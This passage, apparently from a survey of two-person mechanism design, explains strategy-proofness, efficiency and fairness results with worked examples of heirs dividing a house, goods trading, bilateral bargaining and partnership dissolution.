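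Whoever goes first can end up with a bad outcome if they are wrong about what the other party wants. Suppose Ann believes that Bob wants the bus stop in the middle of the road, when he actually wants it at the end. In the multimatum she offers him the first third and the last third, including the last third only to make her offer large enough. Bob picks the very end, which is the worst place for her. The same can happen under shortlisting if a supposedly hopeless candidate turns out to be the other party's favourite.

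In both cases the result is still efficient, because Bob gets his favourite, but Ann loses the protection that the compromise was meant to give her. Philippe Aghion and colleagues have criticised subgame-perfect mechanisms in general for relying on complete information. Echenique and Núñez reply that these results do not strictly apply to a game like theirs, with a continuous range of moves, but the problem in the bus stop example requires only one wrong belief.

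## Efficiency when telling the truth must always pay

If Ann's best move never depended on what Bob wanted, her wrong belief about him could not hurt her. Strategy-proof mechanisms have this property because each person reports their own preferences, and honesty is a best choice whatever the other reports. How much efficiency Ann and Bob must give up in return depends on whether they are choosing one outcome for both, trading goods or deciding who gets a house.

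### Choosing one outcome

If the plot has only two possible uses, the rule "build the workshop unless both prefer the orchard" is strategy-proof, anonymous and efficient. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that with three or more possible outcomes and every strict ranking allowed, a strategy-proof rule that doesn't use chance must be dictatorial.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, then considered rules that turn people's rankings into a lottery. Such a rule is strategy-proof if an honest ranking maximises a person's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits the ranking. One strategy-proof rule draws a ballot at random and chooses its top option. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule randomly selects either one person whose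 ballot alone counts or a pair of options to choose between.

Voting on a randomly drawn pair of options, with a coin toss to break ties, can select a compromise. Suppose Ann ranks three options *a*, *d*, *b* and Bob ranks them *b*, *d*, *a*. They disagree about every pair, so each option wins a third of the time. But if both rank the options *a*, *d*, *b*, they sometimes draw *d* and *b* and choose *d*, although both prefer *a*. This can happen with any pair, because both people may prefer some third option to both options in the pair.

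Ex post efficiency therefore rules out votes on pairs of options and leaves only a lottery over whose favourite wins, a result that Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein. In this lottery, called a random dictatorship, Ann decides with some fixed probability and Bob decides otherwise. Anonymity makes the two probabilities equal, so with three or more options the only anonymous rule left for two people is a fair coin toss between their favourites.

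The compromise, *d*, must get no chance at all. Suppose that for the opposed rankings above, a rule gave *a* and *b* 40% each and *d* 20%. If Ann moves *b* above *d*, the chance of *a* must stay at 40%. Otherwise, if she cared about almost nothing but *a*, she would submit whichever ranking gave *a* the better chance, even if it were false. Both people now prefer *b* to *d*, so efficiency requires that *d* drop to zero and *b* rise to 60%. If Bob then moves *a* above *d*, *b* must stay at 60% for the same reason. But if Bob changes his ranking first, *b* stays at 40% and *a* rises to 60%, and *a* must stay there when Ann changes hers. The final rankings are the same in both cases, but the rule would have to assign them two different lotteries. The same contradiction arises whenever *d* starts above zero.

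Gibbard thought all these rules "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". That seems right for a town, where one eccentric ballot could decide the outcome. The complaint is weaker for two people who disagree, since neither side has a majority that a coin toss could override. Brandt (2017) is more positive in *Rolling the Dice*, because a lottery with equal chances is much fairer than a fixed dictator.

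Tossing a coin to decide who chooses can miss a compromise that both people would prefer, even if the chances are unequal. Suppose Ann decides with a probability *w* between 0 and 1, and each person's favourite is worth 1 to them and nothing to the other. Both would rather have a compromise worth slightly more than *w* to Ann and slightly more than 1 − *w* to the other person. Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, a strategy-proof rule that is always efficient ex ante must be a fixed dictatorship. An anonymous strategy-proof rule therefore can't always be efficient ex ante, even if it asks people for utilities as well as rankings. Schummer (1997), in *Strategy-proof Allocation for Restricted Economic Domains*, attributes the extension to utilities to unpublished work by Hylland.

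Brandt points out that Gibbard's standard is very strong, since a rule fails it if lying helps someone under even one contrived set of utilities. The proof above relied on Ann caring about almost nothing but *a*. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* therefore studies rules under which a person can gain only a small share of the difference between their best and worst options by lying. For example, Ann and Bob could toss a coin between their favourites, except that when their rankings of three options are exactly opposed, the rule picks the middle option one time in ten. Neither could then gain more than 5% of that difference by lying. Mennle and Seuken prove that the first small relaxation of strategy-proofness brings the greatest improvement, whatever the designer's goal.

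### Trading goods

When Ann and Bob inherited 12 litres of wine and 12 litres of olive oil, a mechanism could give each of them 12 litres in total, in whatever mix was efficient, because they knew each other's tastes. If each simply reports their own tastes, they may gain by lying. Suppose Ann's utility is w²o and Bob's is wo, where w and o are the litres of wine and oil each receives. The rule gives Ann about 7 litres of wine and 5 of oil. She would rather have 8 and 4, and she can get them by claiming that her utility is w⁴o. The result is inefficient, because both would gain if she sold Bob a little wine at 1.5 litres of oil per litre.

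Leonid Hurwicz proved more generally in 1972 that, with two traders and enough possible preferences, no rule is strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational. According to Maskin and Sjöström, he required only that honest reports form a Nash equilibrium. But this must hold whatever Bob's preferences are, so honesty has to be Ann's best reply to every report he might make.

Later work replaced individual rationality with the much weaker condition that nobody is a dictator, someone who always receives all the goods. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin proved this stronger impossibility in 1979, though their proof needed preferences with sudden jumps. Zhou proved it for the standard model in *Inefficiency of Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms in Pure Exchange Economies* (1990).

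The argument below uses an Edgeworth box, a square in which each point stands for one way of dividing the wine and oil. A point's distance from the left edge is the amount of wine Ann gets, and its height above the bottom edge is the amount of oil. Bob gets the rest, measured leftwards and downwards from the top right corner. The argument adapts Schummer's proof to anonymous rules. It assumes that people who prefer one bundle to another also prefer any multiple of the first to the same multiple of the second.

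1. The rule never gives Ann the same mix of goods in two different amounts. Suppose it gave her 6 litres of each for some reports and 7 litres of each for others. Now let her want wine and oil in almost exactly equal proportions. In neither case can this change of taste alter her bundle. Any other bundle that she would now like at least as much is one she already preferred, so she would have lied to get it before. If the rule gave her something worse, she would lie now. Facing this Ann, Bob gets 6 litres of each from one report and 5 from the other, so he would never make the second report honestly. The same holds for Bob's mixes, and a similar argument shows that the rule can't give someone nothing in some cases and some of both goods in others.
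2. If Ann and Bob have the same tastes, the efficient divisions lie on the diagonal between their corners. Anonymity then requires 6 litres of each good for each person.
3. Ann can therefore always get 6 litres of each by copying Bob's report, and Bob can do the same. Neither ever ends up with a bundle they like less than that.
4. Suppose that when Ann is keener on wine than Bob is, the rule gives her 8 litres of wine and 4 of oil. Now change their tastes so that both think a litre of wine is worth slightly less than a litre of oil. Schummer shows how to do this so that the efficient divisions form a path that runs straight from Ann's corner to the current division and then straight to Bob's corner. Every other point on the path gives Ann or Bob their current mix in a different amount, so step 1 excludes it. The rule must still give Ann 8 and 4. But she now prefers 6 and 6, which contradicts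 step 3.

The argument also excludes any other rule that gives both people something when their tastes match. The only remaining rules give everything to the same person every time. Anonymity is therefore impossible here, as is nearly every milder form of sharing.

Allowing fewer tastes leaves people fewer lies to tell, but Schummer shows that the result holds even if each person values a litre of wine at a fixed amount of oil. Suppose the rate is 0.9 litres for Ann and 0.5 for Bob, and a rule gives all the wine to whoever values it more and all the oil to the other. Ann would rather have the oil, and she gets it by claiming a rate of 0.4. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2014), in *Strategy proofness and Pareto efficiency in quasilinear exchange economies*, prove that one of two traders must still be a dictator even when the only unknown about each is a single number, how strongly they like one good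 compared with another.

Some special cases allow sharing. Goswami and colleagues cite work by Nicoló on people who want goods in fixed proportions, for whom trading at a fixed price is efficient and strategy-proof. Biung-Ghi Ju (2001), in *Strategy-Proofness versus Efficiency in Exchange Economies*, gives an example about risk. Ann and Bob share a total that is the same in every state of the world, they agree on the probabilities, and both dislike risk. Giving each half in every state is efficient, however strongly each dislikes risk. The rule is also anonymous, and nobody can manipulate it because it doesn't depend on what they report.

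Otherwise, a strategy-proof rule that shares the goods will sometimes be inefficient. In *Strategy-Proof Exchange*, Barberà and Jackson (1995) found that strategy-proof rules amount to trading at proportions fixed in advance. For example, Ann and Bob could each start with 6 litres of wine and 6 of oil and swap wine for oil one for one, up to the smaller of the amounts they want to swap. With the utilities above, Ann wants 2 more litres of wine, but Bob is content with what he has, so they don't trade. Both would gain from a small trade at 1.5 litres of oil per litre of wine, but if the rule let their reports move the price, they would have a reason to lie.

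### One house and two heirs

Money might resolve the conflict between anonymity and efficiency, because the person who gets the better deal can compensate the other. Suppose Ann and Bob inherit a house that is worth $1 million to Ann and $600,000 to Bob. Giving it to Ann is efficient however much she pays Bob, as long as no money leaves the pair.

A second-price auction is anonymous and makes honesty a dominant strategy. Ann gets the house and pays Bob's report of 6. If there were a seller, the 6 would be the seller's income and nothing would be lost. (Even with a seller, a tight budget can bring the dictator back. *Characterizing incentive compatible, Pareto optimal and sufficiently anonymous constrained combinatorial mechanisms* (2017) studies two bidders, two different items and one bidder with a publicly known budget. If the budget constrains that bidder on every bundle, only dictatorial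 auctions meet its conditions.)

The heirs have no seller to receive Ann's payment of 6. If Bob received it, he would claim that the house was worth just under 10 to him. If they split it equally, he would get 3 by being honest and almost 5 by making the same claim. To keep him honest, the money has to go to an outsider such as a charity. Ann then ends up with 4 and Bob with nothing. Both would do better by tossing a coin for the house, which would give her 5 and him 3 on average.

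A cleverer refund can't solve the problem. Any refund to Ann can depend only on Bob's report, or she would adjust her own report to increase it, and the same applies to Bob. Write *A*(6) for Ann's refund when Bob reports 6, *B*(10) for Bob's refund when Ann reports 10, and so on. If no money is to leave the pair, the two refunds must add up to the price:

| Ann's value | Bob's value | Price | Condition |
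| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | *A*(6) + *B*(10) = 6 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | *A*(10) + *B*(6) = 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | *A*(6) + *B*(6) = 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | *A*(10) + *B*(10) = 10 |

The first two conditions make the four refunds add up to 12, and the last two make them add up to 16. The argument does not assume that Ann and Bob are treated alike, so anonymity does not cause the loss. *Strategy-proof and anonymous allocation mechanisms in economies with an indivisible good* (Zhao, 2024) cites Holmström's proof that every strategy-proof rule that always gives the house to the person who values it most is an auction with such refunds.

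Suppose the heirs instead insist on keeping all the money and accept that the house may go to the wrong person. If both value it at 6, anonymity requires the winner to pay the loser 3, leaving each with 3. If the winner's value rises to 10, strategy-proofness leaves the result unchanged, so an heir who values the house at 6 gets 3 when the other values it at 10. If both value it at 10, the winner pays the loser 5. The heir who loses in that case would therefore gain by claiming 10 when their true value was 6, getting 5 instead of 3. Zhao extends the result to rules that sometimes leave the house unassigned. With two or three people, an anonymous and strategy-proof rule that doesn't use chance can keep all the money in the group only if nobody ever gets the house.

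The remaining question is how small the loss can be. Yves Sprumont introduced a class of anonymous mechanisms called "maxmed", and Mukherjee (2023), in *Pareto optimal anonymous mechanisms*, analyses them for two people. Each mechanism has a reserve price *r*, chosen before anyone reports a value:

- The heir with the higher report gets the house if that report exceeds *r*. If both reports are below *r*, nobody gets it.
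- The winner pays the other's report or *r*, whichever is higher.
- Each heir, whether winner or loser, receives a refund that depends on the other's report. It is zero if that report is below *r*, the excess over *r* if the report is between *r* and 2*r*, and *r* if the report is higher still.

Honesty remains a dominant strategy, because neither the price nor the refund depends on an heir's own report. For values of 10 and 6, the reserve price has these effects:

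| Reserve price | Ann ends up with | Bob ends up with | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (second-price auction) | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Nothing is lost if 2*r* lies between the two values. The mechanism then works as if the house had a fixed price of 2*r* and the heir who values it more bought the other's half for *r*. If both values are above 2*r*, the heirs bid the price up and neither gets the excess. If both are below 2*r*, some money or the house itself is wasted. Since the designer has to choose *r* without knowing the values, any choice can lead to a loss.

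Mukherjee proves that, under five conditions, the maxmed mechanisms are exactly those that no other mechanism improves on, meaning that none does at least as well for both heirs at every pair of values and better for someone at some pair. The mechanism must be anonymous and strategy-proof, never need outside money, and leave nobody with less than zero. The fifth condition is that neither heir can change whether the other gets the house without changing whether they get it themselves. The second-price auction is a maxmed mechanism, so no other mechanism improves on it in this sense, although it loses 6 in this example.

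Chance offers another anonymous method that never sends money away. Ann and Bob toss a coin for provisional ownership of the house, and the winner sells it to the other at a price of 8, set in advance, if both agree. If Ann wins the toss, she keeps the house. If Bob wins, he sells it to her, which leaves him with 8 and her with 2. On average she gets 6 and he gets 4, exactly as under the maxmed mechanism with a reserve price of 4. The results differ when both values fall on the same side of 8:

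| Ann's value | Bob's value | Average loss with the coin and a price of 8 | Loss with a reserve price of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The coin loses value when it leaves the house with the heir who values it less, while the maxmed mechanism loses money. Which loss is smaller depends on the heirs' likely values. Whoever sets the price has to estimate those values, though the heirs don't. If the heirs could also rely on such estimates, and telling the truth had to be each heir's best choice only on average, they could balance the payments and still give the house to the heir who values it more.

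## Trade and partnerships with private values

Suppose that Ann and Bob inherited equal shares of the house. Each knows their own value for it, and each thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere from nothing to $1 million. They report their values, and the heir with the higher report gets the house. With values in millions of dollars, the heir who reports *v*ᵢ also receives

(*v*ⱼ² − *v*ᵢ²)/2

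from the other heir, who reports *v*ⱼ. A negative amount is a payment. If the house is worth $1 million to Ann and $600,000 to Bob and both are honest, she gets the house and pays him $320,000. She ends up with $680,000 and he ends up with $320,000. In the second-price auction that gave the payment to charity, they ended up with $400,000 and nothing.

The procedure is anonymous, because swapping the reports swaps the results. It is also efficient, and no money leaves the family, provided that both heirs are honest. Suppose Bob is honest, and Ann's value is *v* but she reports *r*. She gets the house with probability *r* and pays *r*²/2, and she receives half the square of Bob's value, which averages 1/6. Her expected payoff is

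*rv* − *r*²/2 + 1/6.

This is largest when *r* = *v*, so she does best by reporting honestly, which gives her *v*²/2 + 1/6 on average. The same holds for Bob, so honest reporting is a Bayesian equilibrium.

Honesty is not a dominant strategy here. If Bob knew that Ann would report $1 million, he would report zero and collect $500,000 instead of $320,000. Honesty is best only on average. According to Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed that this weaker standard makes efficiency possible without outside money. Myerson and Satterthwaite add that some people may expect to do worse under such a procedure than by staying out.

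### Shares in the house

If Ann stays out, she keeps half the house, which is worth *v*/2 to her. She gains least from taking part when her value is $500,000, and even then she expects about $292,000, compared with $250,000 from her share. Both heirs therefore gain on average from taking part, whatever their values.

An heir who places a middling value on the house gains least because she is as likely to sell as to buy. Someone sure to sell would want to exaggerate the house's value, and someone sure to buy would want to understate it. A co-owner does not know which she will be, so the two incentives offset each other, and it takes little money to induce her to report her value honestly.

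Now suppose that Ann's share is *s*. Staying out is worth *sv* to her, so her expected gain from taking part is *v*²/2 + 1/6 − *sv*. This is smallest when *v* = *s*, where it equals 1/6 − *s*²/2, which is negative if her share is above about 57.7%. If she owned 70% and valued the house at $700,000, she would expect about $412,000 from the procedure and give up a share worth $490,000.

Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, solve this with a side payment before anyone reports a value. The payment depends on the shares but not on the reports, so it leaves the incentive to be honest unchanged. For a split of 70% to 30%, their formula has Bob pay Ann $100,000, after which both expect to gain at least $22,000 or so from taking part. Such a payment can work only if the smallest gains of the two heirs add up to at least zero:

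(1/6 − *s*²/2) + (1/6 − (1 − *s*)²/2) ≥ 0.

This holds when *s* is between about 0.21 and 0.79. The side payment does not spoil anonymity if ownership counts as an input.

No other efficient procedure works for a wider range of *s*. If the higher value always wins, an heir with value *v* gets the house with probability *v*. An heir with a slightly higher value could copy that heir's report and do better than that heir by *v* times the difference in their values. Adding up these differences shows that each heir's expected payoff must be *v*²/2 plus a constant. The house is worth 2/3 on average to whoever values it more, and the two *v*²/2 terms average 1/6 each, so if all the money stays in the family, the two constants add up to 1/3. Ann needs a constant of at least *s*²/2 to take part, and Bob needs one of at least (1 − *s*)²/2. These minimums can't add up to more than 1/3, which gives the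 same limits on *s* as before.

If Ann owns the whole house, she needs a constant of 1/2, but only 1/3 is available. Efficient trade would then require an outsider to contribute at least the difference, 1/6, or about $167,000.

Cramton and colleagues prove a general result for any number of partners whose values come independently from the same distribution. Partners can always dissolve a partnership efficiently if their shares are equal, and never if one person owns everything. The ownership splits that allow efficient dissolution form a symmetric set centred on equal shares. Any split that leaves at least two people with a share allows it for some distribution of values.

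### Bidding instead of reporting

The heirs do not need to report their values to an arbitrator who knows the formula. In the bidding game that Cramton and colleagues recommend, each heir pays their own bid to the other, and the higher bidder gets the house. In equilibrium, an heir who values the house at *v* million dollars bids *v*²/2 million. Ann values it at $1 million and bids $500,000, and Bob values it at $600,000 and bids $180,000. Ann therefore pays Bob a net $320,000, as before.

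The losing heir can regret having taken part. If the house is worth $600,000 to Ann and $500,000 to Bob, Bob receives only $55,000 for a half share that was worth $250,000 to him. An heir who dislikes risk might refuse to take part.

Cramton and colleagues also consider an ordinary sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the loser half of a price between the two bids. When the price is the average of the bids, the equilibrium bid for these values is two thirds of the heir's value plus $167,000. The two procedures give an heir of any given value the same average payoff, but the actual payments can differ a great deal:

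| Ann's value | Bob's value | Worth of Bob's half to him | He gets in the bidding game | He gets in the auction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 | $320,000 | $350,000 |
| $600,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $55,000 | $267,000 |

The auction is more familiar and relies less on the heirs' willingness to take risks. It also lets equal partners dissolve their partnership efficiently whatever the distribution of values, so nobody has to estimate that distribution before writing the rules. But because it ignores ownership shares, when values are spread evenly it works only if neither partner owns more than 57.7%, whereas the bidding game with side payments works for shares up to 79%.

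### One owner and one buyer

Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a seller who owns an object and a buyer who wants it. Their theorem has these premises:

- Each person knows their own value. The other person's value is an independent draw from a known range, and every value in that range is possible.
- The two ranges overlap.
- Both people are neutral about risk, and an extra dollar is worth the same to them whether or not they have the object.
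- Honest reporting is a Bayesian equilibrium.
- Neither person, whatever their value, expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal subsidises it.

It follows that no procedure can make the buyer and seller trade exactly when the buyer values the object more. The argument is about honest reports, but the result also covers other kinds of bargaining. If haggling had an efficient equilibrium, the two could report their values to a computer that haggled for them as they would have. Reporting honestly would then be an efficient equilibrium of that procedure, which the result rules out.

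The theorem does not assume anonymity, so a procedure cannot escape it by favouring one side. When each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to $1 million, the gains from efficient trade average one-sixth of $1 million, or about $167,000. By the formula above, an efficient procedure must give a sole owner an average gain of at least $167,000 to keep her honest and willing to take part, and it must give the buyer the same. Together, the two sides require at least twice the gains that trade produces.

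Myerson and Satterthwaite also work out the best that the buyer and seller can do without a subsidy, which is to trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $250,000. This captures about 84% of the possible gains, but they trade only 28% of the time, when trade would be worthwhile half the time.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple game that achieves this result. Both people name a price, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In the equilibrium that achieves the result, a seller who values the house at $400,000 asks for about $517,000, and a buyer who values it at $600,000 offers about $483,000, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $200,000.

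These rules do not favour either role. If we match a seller whose value is *v* with a buyer whose value is 1 − *v*, as in the relabelling of Myerson's earlier example, the two shade their prices by the same amount. The obstacle to efficiency is the initial ownership. An arbitrator who could compel an owner to take part could get an efficient result with the heirs' formula, but an owner who valued the house at $1 million would expect to end up with only about $667,000.

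### Which premises matter

The theorem requires every value in the two ranges to be possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Only a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3 can gain from trade, and a fixed price of 2 produces exactly those trades. In the example with sellers at $0 or $80 and buyers at $20 or $100, no single price produces every worthwhile trade, because the $80 seller needs at least $80 and the $20 buyer would pay at most $20. Even a small chance of intermediate values in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example would make the impossibility result apply.

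*Bargaining among partners* (Loertscher and Marx, 2024) studies two people with any ownership shares and any degree of bargaining power, represented as the weight the procedure gives to each person's payoff. If the ranges of the two people's possible values overlap, efficiency requires equal weights but not equal shares. If the ranges do not overlap, ownership shares do not affect efficiency, but unequal bargaining power still can.

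For example, suppose Ann owns a house that she values at $600,000 and can make Bob a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Bob's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $1.2 million and $2.2 million. Ann's best price is $1.4 million, so Bob refuses a fifth of the time even though he always values the house more than she does. If his value were between $2 million and $3 million instead, her best price would be $2 million, which he would always accept. Loertscher and Marx find that once the gap between the parties' values is large enough, bargaining is efficient whoever owns the object and whoever has the bargaining power.

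The assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same with or without the object is also open to doubt. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops it and finds that efficient trade is possible if people's utility does not respond too strongly to their private information. A later version adds that enough risk aversion, or a strong enough effect of wealth on what people will pay, also makes efficient trade possible. Garratt and Pycia consider the required levels realistic. This is a serious qualification for a house, which may be worth more than everything else its owner has.

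A partnership is more complicated if one partner's information would change the other's value. Suppose Ann manages a shop she owns with Bob and knows that its lease will soon become expensive. Bob would pay less for the shop if he knew this too. Moldovanu surveys such cases in *How to Dissolve a Partnership* and finds that unequal information becomes a major obstacle to efficiency, whereas unequal ownership is the main obstacle when each partner's value depends only on what that partner knows.

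### Naming a price and letting the other choose

Many two-person partnerships have a buy-sell clause, under which one partner names a price and the other decides whether to buy or sell at that price. The clause has the same asymmetry as divide-and-choose. Cramton and colleagues criticise it as inefficient because the first partner generally will not name a price equal to their own value.

With equal shares in the house and the same values as before, suppose Ann names a price of *p* for the whole house, so that half costs *p*/2. Bob sells if his value is below *p*, which happens with probability *p*, and otherwise he buys. Ann's expected payoff is

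*p*(*v* − *p*/2) + (1 − *p*)*p*/2 = *p*(*v* + 1/2) − *p*²,

which is largest when *p* is halfway between her own value and $500,000. If the house is worth $900,000 to her, she names $700,000, because she expects to buy and wants to pay less. If Bob's value is $800,000, he buys the house although it is worth more to her.

The table compares the clause with other procedures for equal co-owners. The amounts are averages, rounded to the nearest thousand.

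| Procedure | Ann | Bob | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bidding game or auction | $333,000 | $333,000 | $667,000 |
| Buy-sell clause, Ann names the price | $271,000 | $385,000 | $656,000 |
| Coin toss for the house, then the best feasible resale | $320,000 | $320,000 | $641,000 |
| Coin toss for the house, no resale | $250,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |

The clause wastes little but divides the gains very unevenly. Ann gains about $21,000 by naming a price rather than keeping her share, while Bob gains about $135,000 by choosing. Tossing a coin to decide who names the price would remove the bias before the toss but would not recover the lost $10,000.

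Tossing a coin for the house itself wastes more, because the winner becomes the sole owner and efficient resale is then impossible. Cramton and colleagues make this point about the lottery that the US Federal Communications Commission proposed for awarding cellular telephone licences. They suggest that the applicants should have formed a cartel, which would have been certain to win, and then used the bidding game to decide who got the licence.

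### Fair terms for a buyer and a seller

An anonymous procedure limits how much either of two equal co-owners can get at the other's expense. But anonymity alone allows almost any division between a seller and a buyer who differ in a relevant way and will never change places, so we need another standard of fairness for them.

In *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms*, Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag (2025) ask how much trade various fairness standards would prevent. Much of their analysis concerns a seller whose good costs nothing to supply, such as a digital file. A price of zero is then efficient, but the seller earns nothing. Dividing the gains equally sounds fairer, and a seller who knew the buyer's value could do it by charging half that value.

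When the buyer's value is private, requiring equal gains can lose most of the possible gains from trade. Suppose the value lies between $1 and $1 million, and the chance that it is at least *p* dollars is 1/*p*. Any price in this range then brings the seller $1 on average, and no procedure that gives the buyer an incentive to be honest can bring in more. Equal gains therefore total at most $2 on average, although the file is worth about $14.82 to the buyer on average.

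A price of about $368,000 equalises the average gains at $1 each, but only about one buyer in 368,000 would pay it. Lowering the price to $1 would leave the seller's average gain at $1 and raise the buyer's to about $13.82. The equal division is therefore not Pareto efficient, even among procedures in which nobody gains by lying. As the range of values widens, the share of the possible gains that the equal division achieves falls towards zero.

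Babaioff and colleagues instead require each side to get the same fraction of the most it could get, an idea that they take from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and call KS-fairness. They judge both sides' gains ex ante. For a buyer whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to $1, the buyer's best result is an average gain of $0.50, at a price of zero. The seller's best is $0.25, at a price of $0.50. A price of $0.20 gives each side 64% of its best and preserves 96% of the possible gains. Here is how it compares with other standards:

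| Standard | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Possible gains preserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency alone | $0 | $0 | $0.50 | 100% |
| KS-fairness | $0.20 | $0.16 | $0.32 | 96% |
| Nash's product | $0.25 | $0.19 | $0.28 | 94% |
| Equal gains | $0.33 | $0.22 | $0.22 | 89% |
| Seller's choice | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.125 | 75% |

In the example with values up to $1 million, the KS-fair price is about $0.94. Each side gets 94% of what it could get by dictating the terms, and every buyer buys. But the buyer's average gain is nearly 15 times the seller's, so anyone who cares about equal gains will reject this standard, which is based on taking those maximum gains as a fair measure of what each side deserves.

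Babaioff and colleagues prove that some KS-fair procedure always preserves at least half of the best feasible gains, meaning the most that any voluntary and unsubsidised procedure could achieve. If a coin toss decides who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, each side gets at least half of its best result on average, because making the offer gives a side its best result. If one side gets a smaller fraction of its best than the other, that side can make the offer more often until the fractions match. Its fraction only rises, so both sides end up with at least half of their best. The best feasible gains cannot exceed the sum of the two sides' best results, so the procedure preserves at least half of those gains.

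The standard therefore usually calls for a biased coin. In the example where the buyer's value is between 0 and $1, a fair coin would give the seller 50% of the seller's best payoff and the buyer 62.5% of the buyer's. If the seller made the offer four times out of seven, each would get about 57%, but a fixed price of $0.20 would give each 64%.

In general, no guarantee better than half is possible. In the example that proves this, nearly all the gains come from selling to ordinary buyers, but the seller can earn much more by selling only to rare rich ones. Selling to ordinary buyers more often gives the buyer a larger fraction of the most the buyer could gain, and the seller a correspondingly smaller fraction of the most the seller could gain. The two fractions are equal only when ordinary buyers get the good about half the time.

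Milder distributions allow much better results if the seller's cost is known. Suppose the buyer's virtual value, the quantity that Myerson's auction uses to rank bidders, never falls as the buyer's value rises. Some fixed price is then KS-fair and preserves at least 85.1% of the possible gains, but Babaioff and colleagues construct an example in which no KS-fair procedure preserves more than 87.7%. These figures rise to 91.3% and 94.4% if we also assume that, as the price goes up, a further small increase never becomes less likely to drive away a willing buyer.

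When the seller's value is also private, even the best feasible procedure can fall well short of the full gains. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that this procedure always secures at least half of the full gains and that no higher guarantee is possible. Some KS-fair procedure therefore always secures at least a quarter. Liu and colleagues also cite recent work on using a fair coin to decide who makes the offer. This method always secures at least 1/e of the full gains, or about 37%, but in some cases it secures no more than 44%.

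KS-fairness concerns expected gains before anyone knows their value. Babaioff and colleagues show that requiring equal fractions after people learn their own values, or after both values become known, would prevent all trade. Bachoc, Colomboni and Kaufmann (2026), in *Repeated Bilateral Trade*, instead study a platform that must post a price before it learns the traders' values. They score each completed trade on both sides' gains and look for the price with the highest average score.

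Their scores range from the smaller of the two gains, after the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off, to the square root of the gains' product, after Nash. If one side gains $10 and the other $40, the Rawlsian score is 10 and the Nash score is 20. Whenever the two sides' values allow trade, every score is highest at the price halfway between those values.

Swapping the two gains never changes the score, so the score is anonymous in the welfare economists' sense. This kind of anonymity does not always prevent waste. In the example where the buyer's value can reach $1 million, the Rawlsian score is the same for every price from $1 to $500,000, even though the buyer's average gain falls from $13.82 at the lowest price to $0.69 at the highest.

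### When only the fallback is private

Two people can also know everything about the possible agreements but not how bad failing to agree would be for the other. Suppose Ann and Bob can agree on which of them gets an indivisible dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they don't agree. Neither knows how much the other dislikes risk, but both know that each would rather toss a coin for the dollar than take the 25 cents.

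Ann and Bob are bargaining over a dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. If the dollar has utility 1, nothing has utility 0, and 25 cents has utility 0.45 for Ann, who is cautious, and 0.25 for Bob, Nash's solution gives Ann the dollar with probability 0.6. An arbitrator using this rule would have to ask each of them how much they liked the 25 cents. Under an efficient rule they always reach an agreement, so their answers affect only who is likely to win the dollar, and each would give whatever answer made their own chance highest.

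van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, prove that this is a general problem. If the Pareto frontier is a straight line and every combination of fallbacks is possible, a person's expected result under an efficient procedure cannot depend on their fallback. If the problem and the procedure are also symmetric, each person must expect exactly what a fair coin toss between the two favourites would give them.

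An honest player's expected result is the same whatever their fallback. When the two fallbacks are independent, this holds because a player would otherwise report whichever fallback gave the best expected result. It is more surprising when the fallbacks are related, because each player could then use their own fallback to judge how plausible the other's claim is. The proof treats the reports as moves in a game. Efficiency makes the two results add up to the same total whatever the reports, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. In any such game, each player has a strategy, possibly a random one, that guarantees them a certain average result, and the two guarantees add up to that total. An honest player must expect at least their guarantee whatever their fallback, or they would use that strategy instead. Neither can expect more, because the other would then get less than their own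 guarantee.

Van Damme and Lang show that a better alternative to an agreement may not help a bargainer if the other side cannot verify it. This contradicts the common advice in Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes*, which tells bargainers to improve their best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA) because "the better your BATNA, the greater your power". Van Damme and Lang's reasoning also applies to a buyer and a seller who both know that trade is worthwhile. If the buyer has enough money, the buyer must pay the same price on average under any efficient and voluntary procedure, whatever the two values are.

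The theorem also rules out dividing the gains equally. If Ann's fallback could be worth either $10 or $40, an efficient procedure would give her the same expected result in both cases. Her gain over her fallback would then be $30 smaller when the fallback is worth $40, but equal division would require the same gain in both cases. When the fallbacks are independent and the parties can pay each other, van Damme and Lang find that insisting on equal gains always leads to disagreement, except possibly when both people have their worst fallback.

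An efficient procedure can respond to people's fallbacks in some cases that the theorem does not cover. It can do so with three people whose fallbacks are related, or with two people if the Pareto frontier is not a straight line and each person has at least three possible fallbacks. If some combinations of fallbacks cannot occur, an arbitrator can threaten disagreement whenever the reports form an impossible pair, and never has to carry out the threat.

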